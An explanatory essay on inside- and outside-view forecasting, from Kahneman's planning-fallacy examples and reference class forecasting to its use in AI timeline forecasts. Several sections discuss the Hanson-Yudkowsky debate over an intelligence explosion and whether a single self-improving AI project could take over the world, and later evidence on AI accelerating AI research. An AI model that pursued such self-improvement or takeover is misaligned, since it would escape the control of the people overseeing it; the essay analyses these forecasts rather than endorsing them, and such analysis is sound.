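# The inside view, the outside view and the dispute over reference classes in AI forecasting

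## What are the inside and outside views, and when does the outside view work better?

A forecaster who takes the inside view reasons from the plan, details and causes of the case at hand. One who takes the outside view looks at how similar past cases ended and expects a similar result. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the distinction in the 1970s to explain why people misjudge how long their projects will take. Since 2008, people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over whether the outside view also works for events with no clear precedent, such as the development of machines as capable as humans.

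The idea grew out of one of Kahneman's own projects. In the 1970s, as he recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*, he assembled a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished, and he recalled the rest taking between seven and ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet moments earlier, his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but by then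 the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, used the distinction to explain how managers take risks. They argued that managers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they neglect past statistics and anchor their predictions on plans and scenarios. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers later summarised the two definitions in a book review, which the economist Robin Hanson (2005) copied to a mailing list in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. An inside forecast considers the intentions of the people involved and the obstacles they face, extrapolates trends and constructs scenarios. An outside forecast ignores those details and uses only the features that have predicted outcomes in other cases. By this definition, a writer who extrapolates from her own rate of progress is taking the inside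 view. The LessWrong forum's entry *inside outside view* notes that writers have since extended the term "outside view" to other methods.

The review also quotes Kahneman and Lovallo's strongest claim, that a forecaster who brings the same intelligence and skill to both methods is "much more likely" to reach a realistic estimate by taking the outside view. The claim therefore does not cover comparisons between a careless choice of past cases and a careful study of the plan.

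Kahneman explains the difference by pointing out that a plan can fail in many ways, most of them too unlikely for anyone to foresee. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with the bureaucracy all delayed his textbook. Suppose a project faces twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, yet a planner who considers the mishaps one at a time could reasonably dismiss each one. The completion times of past projects already include such delays, so a forecaster who uses those times need not imagine their causes.

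### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure for planners. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, gives three steps for what he calls reference class forecasting:

1. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of similar past projects. It must be broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new project.
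2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class.
3. Place the new project in the distribution.

In an invented example, a city budgets £200 million for a tram line, and its planners expect to overrun by 10% at most. Ten earlier tram lines overran their budgets by 0, 5, 10, 20, 25, 35, 45, 50, 60 and 100%, so only three stayed within the planners' 10%. The median overrun is 30%, so for an even chance of staying within budget the city should set aside £200 million × 1.30 = £260 million. Eight of the ten lines overran by 50% or less, so for an 80% chance it should set aside £200 million × 1.50 = £300 million.

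A forecaster may know something about the new line that the ten old ones do not reflect. A longer version of the procedure, which Dan Lovallo and Kahneman published in 2003 and which the online teaching text *The outside view* reproduces, makes room for such knowledge. The forecaster first makes an intuitive estimate for the new case. She then judges how closely estimates of that kind have tracked outcomes, as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1, and moves her estimate towards the average of the class:

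corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In the tram example, the class average is 35% and the planners' intuitive estimate is 10%. If *r* is 0.4, the corrected overrun is 35 + 0.4 × (10 − 35) = 25%, which gives a budget of £250 million. The forecast would equal the class average if *r* were 0 and the planners' estimate if *r* were 1. Flyvbjerg is stricter about adjustments and would let managers budget for a smaller overrun only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did on the earlier projects.

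### Evidence from ordinary projects

Psychologists use the term "planning fallacy" for people's belief that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their honours theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who had still not finished two semesters later. The students also forecast how long they would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those forecasts averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by then.

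The estimates were still informative, since students who predicted longer times generally did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. The students' knowledge of their own theses helped predict the order in which they would finish, but it misled them about how long they would take.

In a later experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested a remedy. They gave 123 students a one-hour computer tutorial to complete within one or two weeks and asked them to predict when they would finish. A control group only made predictions. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then described how they might end up finishing the tutorial at their usual time. On average, the control group finished 1.3 days later than predicted and the second group 1.0 day later, so recalling the past did little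 by itself. The third group's average error was only 0.1 days.

That removed the bias without making individual predictions more accurate. The typical error, early or late, was 1.9 days in the third group and 1.8 in the control group. The students usually finished about one day before a deadline, but Buehler and colleagues calculated that predictions based only on that habit would have been far too pessimistic for this short task.

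Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, tested reference class forecasting for personal projects in four studies with 1,425 people and found less optimistic bias in three of them.

Public works also overrun their cost forecasts, with far more money at stake. In Flyvbjerg's database, roads cost on average 20.4% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and rail projects 44.7% more. Rail passenger numbers came in 51.4% below forecast. Cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and crude models don't explain these errors, because errors from those sources would scatter around zero and shrink as planners learned.

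Flyvbjerg blames both honest optimism and what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval. He later criticised Lovallo and Kahneman, in *Delusions of Success* (2013), for underrating this "cooking" of forecasts. His point complicates the use of his own data as evidence about reasoning, because a rigged forecast doesn't show how well an honest planner would have done by studying the details. The transport record therefore probably makes the inside view look worse than it is.

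The British government adopted the method in 2004. Local authorities seeking national funding for a transport project had to raise their cost estimates by a percentage, called an uplift, based on past overruns. The uplift depended on the type of project and on how much risk of a further overrun the funder would accept.

| Type of project | Past projects in the class | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk of overrun |
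|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

The engineering firm Ove Arup applied these figures to Edinburgh's planned Tram Line 2 in October 2004. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the estimate was £357 million (255 × 1.40) for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million (255 × 1.57) for an 80% chance. Flyvbjerg presents this as the first practical use of the method. It is weak evidence of accuracy because it compares two forecasts without checking either against a final cost. According to *Looking Outside*, in the magazine strategy+business, Denmark and Switzerland have enacted similar measures.

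### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Tetlock and Mellers's team, the Good Judgment Project, won a series of tournaments in forecasting world events, which a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. During the tournaments, the team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or training that took less than an hour. The first item on the training's checklist was to look for comparison classes, another name for reference classes. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that, over four years, the training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, as measured by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. The checklist also covered other habits, such as averaging several estimates, and Chang and colleagues did not isolate the effect of each.

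Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied the reasons forecasters wrote for their forecasts. One question from 2019 was whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer-range missile that summer. One forecaster speculated about how Kim Jong-un behaves when he feels ignored, while another noted that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues trained a text classifier to detect the second kind of reasoning and found that the most accurate forecasters used it more often. This is a correlation, and good forecasters may differ from others in many ways. But it fits the advice that Tetlock's work made popular, to start from the base rate (how often the outcome occurred in the reference class) and then adjust for the particulars. Karvetski and colleagues add that there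 is "no guarantee" the outside view will do better. A shrewd reading of an unusual leader will sometimes be more accurate than a base rate taken from cases that do not belong together.

Theses, railways and tournament questions are mostly new cases that resemble many old ones. The tournament questions also had short horizons, generally more than a month and less than a year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. There is little dispute about using the outside view for cases like these. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who rejects the outside view for some questions about AI, recommends it without reservation in *Planning Fallacy* for anyone doing something broadly similar to earlier projects. Flyvbjerg concedes that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that a method built on precedent may miss outcomes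 more extreme than any seen before.

Kahneman called the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years the textbook took "surely a fluke" and said it should not count as evidence for the method. He relied instead on the general argument that the outside view will indicate roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

### The reference class problem

Choosing a reference class is difficult because every event belongs to many classes. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a stock example from philosophy in which some people slipped into a rodeo without paying. Ten of the people there are former Boy Scouts, and nine of those paid. Three are Canadians, and two of those paid. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he didn't pay is 10% if we count him among the scouts and 33% if we count him among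 the Canadians. Combining the two classes does not help, since Alfred is the only Canadian former scout at the rodeo. This reference class problem arises whenever an event belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more frequent in one than in the other.

A forecaster needs some idea of what produces an outcome to choose between reference classes. Lovallo and Kahneman describe a manager planning a plant to make olefins, a group of basic chemicals, with a new processing technology. The obvious class is existing olefin plants, but a better one may be chemical plants of any kind that were the first to use a new process, because the novelty may affect the result more than the product does. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (a person with a top record in forecasting tournaments), considers how long Kim Jong-un will live. One could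 compare him with North Korean men of his age, his own relatives or other dictators. The class that seems most apt is dictators of small nuclear powers who saw Muammar Gaddafi die after giving up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. The essay concludes that a reference class always depends on a model of the world, and it recommends consulting several models. On that account, the outside view needs some inside-view reasoning to get started.

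Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks for someone who makes a great many predictions. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that estimate each patient's chance of readmission and look equally accurate overall. The hospital can treat the patients on whom the models disagree as a separate reference class. Say there are 1,000 such patients (the figures are invented), and the first model gives them an average chance of 40% while the second gives 20%. If 220 of them return, the first model is badly wrong about this group, and the hospital can correct it. By repeating this check, the hospital can correct the models until they differ substantially for only a few patients. The method works because the hospital sees hundreds of outcomes. For a single patient it sees only one, and a single readmission is compatible with a forecast of either 20% or 40%. Roth and Tolbert therefore leave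 the problem unsolved for individual predictions.

### Artificial general intelligence as a hard case

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Its first arrival is a single event, so forecasters have no earlier arrivals to count and can't settle a disagreement by checking a run of outcomes, as the hospital does. They have to use a reference class of other events, and the candidates have little in common. *Multitudinous outside views* suggests that one expert might count AI among supposedly game-changing technologies that had yet to attract much investment, and another might look to the evolution of intelligence. Each choice assumes something about what drives progress in AI, which is largely what the forecasters disagree about.

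Forecasters can still put a probability on an event that has no reference class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recommend Bayesian methods for such cases. The forecaster states a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. The initial estimate is a matter of judgment, so two careful people can start with very different probabilities.

In his 2005 post, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation instead of checking how long similar innovations took. Three years later he used the outside view to argue against Yudkowsky's prediction of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

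## How did Hanson and Yudkowsky use the distinction to argue about an intelligence explosion?

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own design would get better at improving it, and so set off an "intelligence explosion", now also called FOOM. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that very fast growth could follow. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could pull so far ahead of everyone else that it took over the world. They argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange.

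They had already argued about the method in 2005, on the mailing list where Hanson posted the two definitions. Yudkowsky replied that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, because the method needs past cases that nearly repeat one another. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before them, and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had picked this class with a good idea of what he would find in it. He said Kahneman's textbook was different because anyone could see that the right comparison was with other curriculum projects.

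### Hanson's growth modes

In June 2008, in the blog post *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson complained that nearly everyone who wrote about a "singularity", by which he meant a sudden and lasting jump in the growth rate, did so by imagining how it might happen. He proposed looking at earlier jumps instead, and counted four: the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each began what he called a growth mode, a long period in which the economy, or its forerunner, doubled at a steady rate. The figures below come from his IEEE Spectrum article of the same month, *Economics Of The Singularity*, and from an essay of his that Finney (2004) copied to a mailing list.

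| Growth mode | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | Size of the largest brain | 33 million years | – | 16 |
| Hunting | Human population | 225,000 years | 150 times | 9 |
| Farming | Human population | 900 years | 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | World economic output | 15 years | 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

Hanson reasoned that if the next jump resembled the last two, growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times, and the world economy would soon double every "week to a month". His figures don't quite give that result. A doubling time of fifteen years, or about 5,480 days, would fall to 91 days after a 60-fold speed-up and 22 days after a 250-fold one.

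The shorter times may come from Hanson's 2004 essay, where he estimated that the industrial economy was still accelerating towards a doubling time of about six years, or 2,190 days. Dividing that by 60 and by 250 gives 37 days and 9 days, which is close to a month and a week. But a six-year doubling time is inconsistent with a 60-fold jump from farming to industry, because it would make that jump 150-fold (900 ÷ 6). In the essay, Hanson used jumps of 150 to 300 times and predicted a doubling time of 7 to 16 days. The forecasts therefore run from one week to three months, depending on how one measures the current growth mode.

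Hanson based his timing on the last column of the table. Industry had already doubled more times than hunting or farming did, so a new mode seemed overdue. If industry lasted sixteen doublings, as the era of brain growth did, the next jump would come by about 2075.

He then argued that with each jump, the first people to enter a new mode had gained less at everyone else's expense. A head start now spans fewer generations, so the leaders have less time to displace their rivals. Rivals can also copy new ideas more easily now. And economies have come to depend more on one another. For example, Britain started the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on outsiders. Hanson therefore expected the next jump to produce only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

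That November Hanson added a case much closer to a self-improving AI project. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team never became radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the most important factor, how directly a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities, since Engelbart's tools did little to improve the brains of the people who designed them.

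### Yudkowsky's weak inside view

Yudkowsky gave his general answer in *The Weak Inside View*, a post from November 2008. He wrote that when every part of a problem behaves predictably, people can calculate a result nobody has seen before, as engineers did for the first moon rocket. When a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic, they should take the outside view. But when the underlying causes change, he expected the outside view to fail too, and people to argue about which past cases are similar. He thought the best anyone can do then is take what he called the weak inside view, which means reasoning about the causes and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the support strongly favors one conclusion.

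Yudkowsky illustrated his argument with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every eighteen months to two years. He would not have bet against someone who extended the trend from 2008 to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of minds that think a million times as fast as people, because human thought is one of the causes of the trend. He predicted that progress would then speed up, but he would not say by how much, or even that the curve would stay exponential.

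He also asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between 1/4 and 1/2, which was a modest claim for a pattern with so few cases. He was much more confident about a takeover, putting the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%. He thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

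Someone who thinks a pattern may well break cannot use that pattern alone to rule out an outcome with 99% confidence. Hanson needed further grounds, so he drew on the economics of growth.

### Where the categories come from

Hanson disliked the contrast between "surface" analogies and "deep" causes. He pointed out that we consider a hammer's weight and volume to work out how hard it is to carry, and its colour and texture to judge how it would look on a wall, and that neither description is deeper than the other. He called such simplified descriptions abstractions, and thought they should be judged by whether they had proved useful for the purpose at hand. Thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out the concepts of growth economics on real economies. Yudkowsky preferred to describe history in terms of "optimization", meaning the search through possible designs for ones that work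 better, but he had largely worked out that approach himself and few others had tested it.

Yudkowsky replied that Hanson's categories already contained his conclusion. He wrote that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your ...". He compared two ways of predicting that hemlock will kill Socrates. One is to note that it killed other people who drank it, and the other is to work out what the poison does to nerves and muscles. Working out the poison's effects could give the answer even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Relying on past deaths works only if Socrates resembles the other drinkers in the relevant way, and deciding what is relevant takes some knowledge of causes. On this account, Hanson used a weak inside view to choose his reference class and then took an outside view within it.

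The objection is sound, and it matches what Lovallo and Kahneman's olefin plant example showed about choosing a reference class. But it doesn't establish that Yudkowsky's own causal theory was any good. His favourite example of an event that no trend could have predicted was the first molecule to copy itself, which led over billions of years to birds and squirrels. He admitted that he probably wouldn't have foreseen those either. He also struggled to think of a historical case in which the weak inside view and a simple extrapolation had disagreed, so neither he nor Hanson could say which method is usually more accurate.

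### The Lucas critique and Moore's law

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) identified the Lucas critique in economics as a better-established version of his objection. Economists had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve, while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation in the hope of lowering unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that a pattern seen under one policy may not hold after the policy changes. To predict the effect of such a change, he argued, economists should model the things that produce the pattern, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

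Yudkowsky applied the distinction to a conversation he once had with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He had asked why Kurzweil's chart of Moore's law kept to the same line even after a $1,000 computer had the power of a billion human brains. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the law going. Yudkowsky thought this had cause and effect backwards, because the pace of the law depends on how fast engineers can work.

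Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and that the researchers then start running on those computers themselves. The first doubling takes 18 months. They now think twice as fast, so they do the next 18 months' worth of work in 9 months, and the next in 4.5:

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 ÷ (1 − ½) = 36 months

After three years, computers would be infinitely fast. Yudkowsky did not believe this forecast, because physical limits would intervene, but he used it to show that the same data can support two very different extrapolations. Chips keep improving at a steady rate if Moore's law depends on calendar time, but progress explodes if it depends on the researchers' own working time.

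The result depends heavily on the assumption that only thinking takes time. If half of each 18 months went on building and testing, which faster thinking cannot shorten, successive doublings would take 18, 13.5, 11.25 months and so on, but never less than 9. Progress would level off at twice its original speed. Yudkowsky recognised that researchers would need faster tools as well as faster minds, but he still expected a large speed-up.

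Hanson replied that it is far too easy to invent new theories about the distant future. He wanted people to use concepts that had already worked on familiar problems. Transistor counts, for example, are on record, but nobody has measured the "difficulty" of designing the next chip. Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can go wrong in many ways, but he complained that Hanson's forecasts were more exact than the evidence justified.

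By this stage both men were relying on causal models. Hanson expected the next jump to come from software copies of scanned human brains, because companies could then make skilled workers as fast as they could make computers. Yudkowsky objected that this model accounted for more minds but not for faster, bigger or better-designed ones, which he thought would matter more. Hanson answered that he had left those factors out to keep the model simple, not because he thought them negligible.

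### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky also complained that everyone who took the outside view of AI seemed to reach a different answer. The LessWrong forum user taw had placed the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world" and given such beliefs a success rate of 0%. In his reply, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky pointed out that Hanson's reference class led to a very different prediction. He used the term "reference class tennis" for exchanges in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own.

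Yudkowsky offered a reference class of his own to show how easy it was to find one that suited an argument. It contained the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and it implied that anyone who expects things to carry on much as before will look far too cautious. Nobody could tell beforehand which resemblance would count. If nothing happened, taw could say that AI had resembled the failed prophecies. If the whole economy accelerated, Hanson could say that AI had resembled farming, and if one AI took over, Yudkowsky could say that it had resembled the origin of life.

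Yudkowsky also proposed a test for when to trust the outside view. In his example, a student planned to finish her last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early but finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. She now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. A sensible forecaster would predict 1 day and ignore her reasons for thinking this time is different. The outside view works here because there are many past cases and the new assignment is as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. Yudkowsky compared it to drawing another ball from the same barrel.

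Hanson's growth modes fare badly on this test. AI may be no less like farming than farming is like the growth of animal brains, so in a sense it does resemble the members of the class as closely as they resemble one another, but only because they have so little in common. The table contains just three speed-ups, measured in brain size, population and economic output, and they provide little evidence about what a fourth would look like.

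Hanson had warned in June 2008 that people nearly always find reasons why their own case is an exception, as investors did during the dotcom boom. He thought they did this partly to show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky thought such a warning discouraged people from offering further arguments. Hanson called this unfair, since he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments. He added that the outside and inside views lie on a continuum, from simple features of known value to longer chains of inference.

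The warning is a good reason to distrust excuses, but it doesn't help anyone tell an excuse from a real difference. Hanson's own series consists of real differences. An economist in 1700 who trusted the record of the farming era would have expected output to take another 900 years to double, and would have dismissed any talk of an industrial revolution as special pleading.

### How the predictions have fared

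By 2023, readers could check some of the debate's smaller predictions. Hanson had expected scanned brains to arrive before hand-coded AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. Hanson had also seen promise in Cyc, a project whose staff typed in millions of common-sense facts, but Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless. The leading systems turned out to be neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data, so Yudkowsky was closer on both points, although nobody hand-codes what these networks know.

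Hanson did better on two questions that matter more for a takeover. Yudkowsky had expected AI projects to use such different designs that they could hardly share improvements. Hanson expected the designs to converge, and most developers now use the same one, the transformer. Yudkowsky also guessed that, with the right program, a desktop computer from 2008 could probably run a mind about as capable as a person's. The next decade's advances needed far more computing power than that, as well as better algorithms, and a project that needs a data centre is harder to run in secret.

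By 2026, AI companies faced the practical question of whether AI was speeding up its own development. The independent evaluator METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research. METR later studied the question separately in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

If AI takes over part of the researchers' work, Yudkowsky's point about trends applies directly, because extending an earlier curve assumes that its causes have stayed the same. Faster progress alone would not show that an intelligence explosion will follow, since progress also speeds up at first in the version of the Moore's law example with slow building and testing. It also would not test Hanson's growth modes, which concern the whole economy.

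Events so far look more like Hanson's forecast on whether a single project would win. According to the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR, METR's first Frontier Risk Report covered the most capable internal models at four competing companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No one project has left the others behind. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Yudkowsky predicted a sudden break, which could come after years of close competition. Hanson's stated odds also make the question hard to settle. If a takeover had a 1% chance on his view and a 10% chance on Yudkowsky's, the absence of one would favour Hanson by only 99 to 90.

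Hanson's case also assumed that rivals could copy one another's ideas. If AI speeds up research inside each company while the companies keep their methods secret, a leader could keep its advantage longer than Hanson's history of farming and industry suggests.

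## Is the "outside view" of when AGI will arrive one method or many?

Hanson called his growth modes an outside view, although he had only three speed-ups to compare. Over the next decade, people who forecast AI used the term much more loosely. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo did so himself, and at first he urged others to take the outside view more often. But in a June 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Taboo "Outside View"*, he asked people to drop both "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they were using. On the LessWrong forum, to "taboo" a word means to explain what you mean without it.

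### Kokotajlo's two lists

Kokotajlo listed what people meant by each term, based on his memory of hundreds of conversations. The examples here are lightly adapted from his.

| What people call it | Method | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside view | Reference class forecasting | Count how often other scientific fields reached their most ambitious goals |
| Outside view | Trend extrapolation | Extend the growth of the world economy to the point where it would imply AGI |
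| Outside view | "Foxy" aggregation | Average several forecasts of AGI, with weights chosen by intuition |
| Outside view | Bias correction | Push your date back because people who worry about AI tend to expect it early |
| Outside view | Deference to many people | Adopt the typical answer in a survey of experts |
| Outside view | Anti-weirdness heuristic | Doubt a forecast because it sounds like science fiction |
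| Outside view | Priors | Call AGI unlikely because such events seem rare |
| Inside view | Detailed causal model | Argue that text contains enough structure to train a human-level AI |
| Inside view | Any model at all | Treat AI progress as a function of time and computing power |
| Inside view | Deference to a few people | Adopt the view of the researchers you trust most |
| Inside view | Detailed imagining | Picture today's systems a trillion times larger and judge what they could do |
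| Inside view | Trend extrapolation with a reason | Extend the trend in computing power because it drives AI progress |
| Inside view | Expertise | Judge from neuroscience how soon engineers could copy the brain's principles |

Some methods are called both inside and outside views. Deference, for example, counts as an outside view when the forecaster trusts a large group and as an inside view when she trusts a small one. By the original definition, only reference class forecasting is an outside view. Kokotajlo guessed that about 20% of the uses of the term he heard involved a reference class. One reader replied that, in his experience, speakers usually made their method clear.

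One of Kokotajlo's three complaints was that a listener who hears "on the outside view, AGI is unlikely soon" can't tell how the speaker reached that conclusion. When he asked, some people had a reference class and a dataset, while others just found the idea weird.

He also disliked how people combined their views. They would collect outside-view estimates, add inside-view ones if they felt expert enough, and average everything with intuitive weights. Many thought they were following Tetlock's advice, but Tetlock tells everyone to adjust the base rate, not only experts. He also has forecasters break a question into parts before they look for base rates, which already takes some thought about how what is being forecast works.

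His last complaint was that other methods benefit from the reputation of reference class forecasting. Suppose a forecaster thinks her friends are too excited about AI, so she moves her date for AGI ten years later and calls this the outside view. She chose the size of the correction by intuition, whereas Kahneman would have taken it from past cases, and she ignored any bias in the other direction. The evidence from student theses and railways does not support her method.

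Kokotajlo suggested more specific terms instead, including "reference class forecasting", "trend extrapolation", "deference", "bias correction", "my model", "intuition" and "wild guess". Anyone who appeals to a prior should say where it came from. He later added "analogy" for comparisons that rest on fewer cases or looser similarities, which fairly describes Hanson's growth modes. He thought every item on both lists had its uses, and wrote, "I love reference classes!"

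### Davidson's reference classes

Kokotajlo's example of someone who did have reference classes was Tom Davidson. Davidson was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined a person who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns how much effort went into the field and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked how likely the person should think AGI is by the end of 2036.

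The calculation starts from the first-trial probability *f*, the chance that researchers build AGI in their first year of trying. Suppose *f* is 1/300. Davidson treats this as if the person had already seen 300 trials and one success, which he calls a virtual success. Every year without AGI adds a failure. After *n* such years, the record shows one success in 300 + *n* trials, so in general:

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*)

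By 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI, which lowered the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364. The change is small because someone who starts at 1/300 expects a long wait, with only an even chance of AGI within 299 years.

The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is the product of the chances of failing in each year, 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Almost everything cancels, which leaves 363/379, or 95.8%, so the chance of AGI is 4.2%. For any *f*, the same steps give a chance of AGI of 16 ÷ (1/*f* + 79).

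| First-trial probability | Calculation | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 16 ÷ 81 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 16 ÷ 179 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 16 ÷ 379 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 16 ÷ 1,079 | 1.5% |

These results agree with Davidson's. He writes out one factor too many in the calculation for 1/2, but this changes the answer by less than a percentage point. The value 1/2 comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, whose rule of succession treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start. Davidson rejected it for AGI because it would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten.

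He looked for a better value in four reference classes.

| Reference class | What it suggests for *f* | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or perhaps 1/300 | Weakly |
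| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the ambitious technologies, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, his cautious figure assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century. The conjectures have the best data, from an AI Impacts study of how long they stayed open, but he doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. No class had both good data and a close resemblance to AGI. He chose 1/300, within a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, by judgement, not a formula. He thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more.

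The base rate for conjectures has changed since 2021. The 1/170 figure describes a period when people did the proving. AI systems now prove conjectures too, so it no longer indicates how long an open problem will last. It can still show how quickly people solve hard problems, which is what Davidson wanted from it. But AI now also helps to build AI, so a rate based on human effort alone may be too low for AGI. Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law applies here, because the causes that produced the rate have since changed.

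Instead of treating each calendar year as a trial, Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fit in before 2036. His central estimates of the chance of AGI by then were 4% with calendar years, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power. He gave each version 30% of the weight and left 10% for the possibility that nobody can build AGI. A simple weighted average is 0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%. His full calculation, which also revises the weights after the failures so far and allows for a later start to serious research, gives about 8% as well. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

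Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) identifies the reference classes and the upward adjustments from the other kinds of trial as the most important parts of the framework. Those adjustments raise the estimate from 4% to 8%, and Davidson set the weights by intuition. So even this model, which he describes as an outside view, mixes several of the methods on Kokotajlo's lists.

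Every version assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and leaves out how capable AI has become. Davidson thought this omission made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems of the time were far from AGI. It can make the estimates too low when systems are much more capable.

### Why Cotra's model is on both lists

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. She then forecast when someone could afford it. Epoch AI calls this an inside view because it assumes that computing power is the main bottleneck, which is a claim about how AI works. But people also use "outside view" for comparing AI with something that already exists and for extending trends, and Cotra did both, using the brain for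 comparison and extending trends in prices and spending. Kokotajlo explained that the label depends on the alternative, so her model is an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, but an outside view compared with trusting the head of an AI company.

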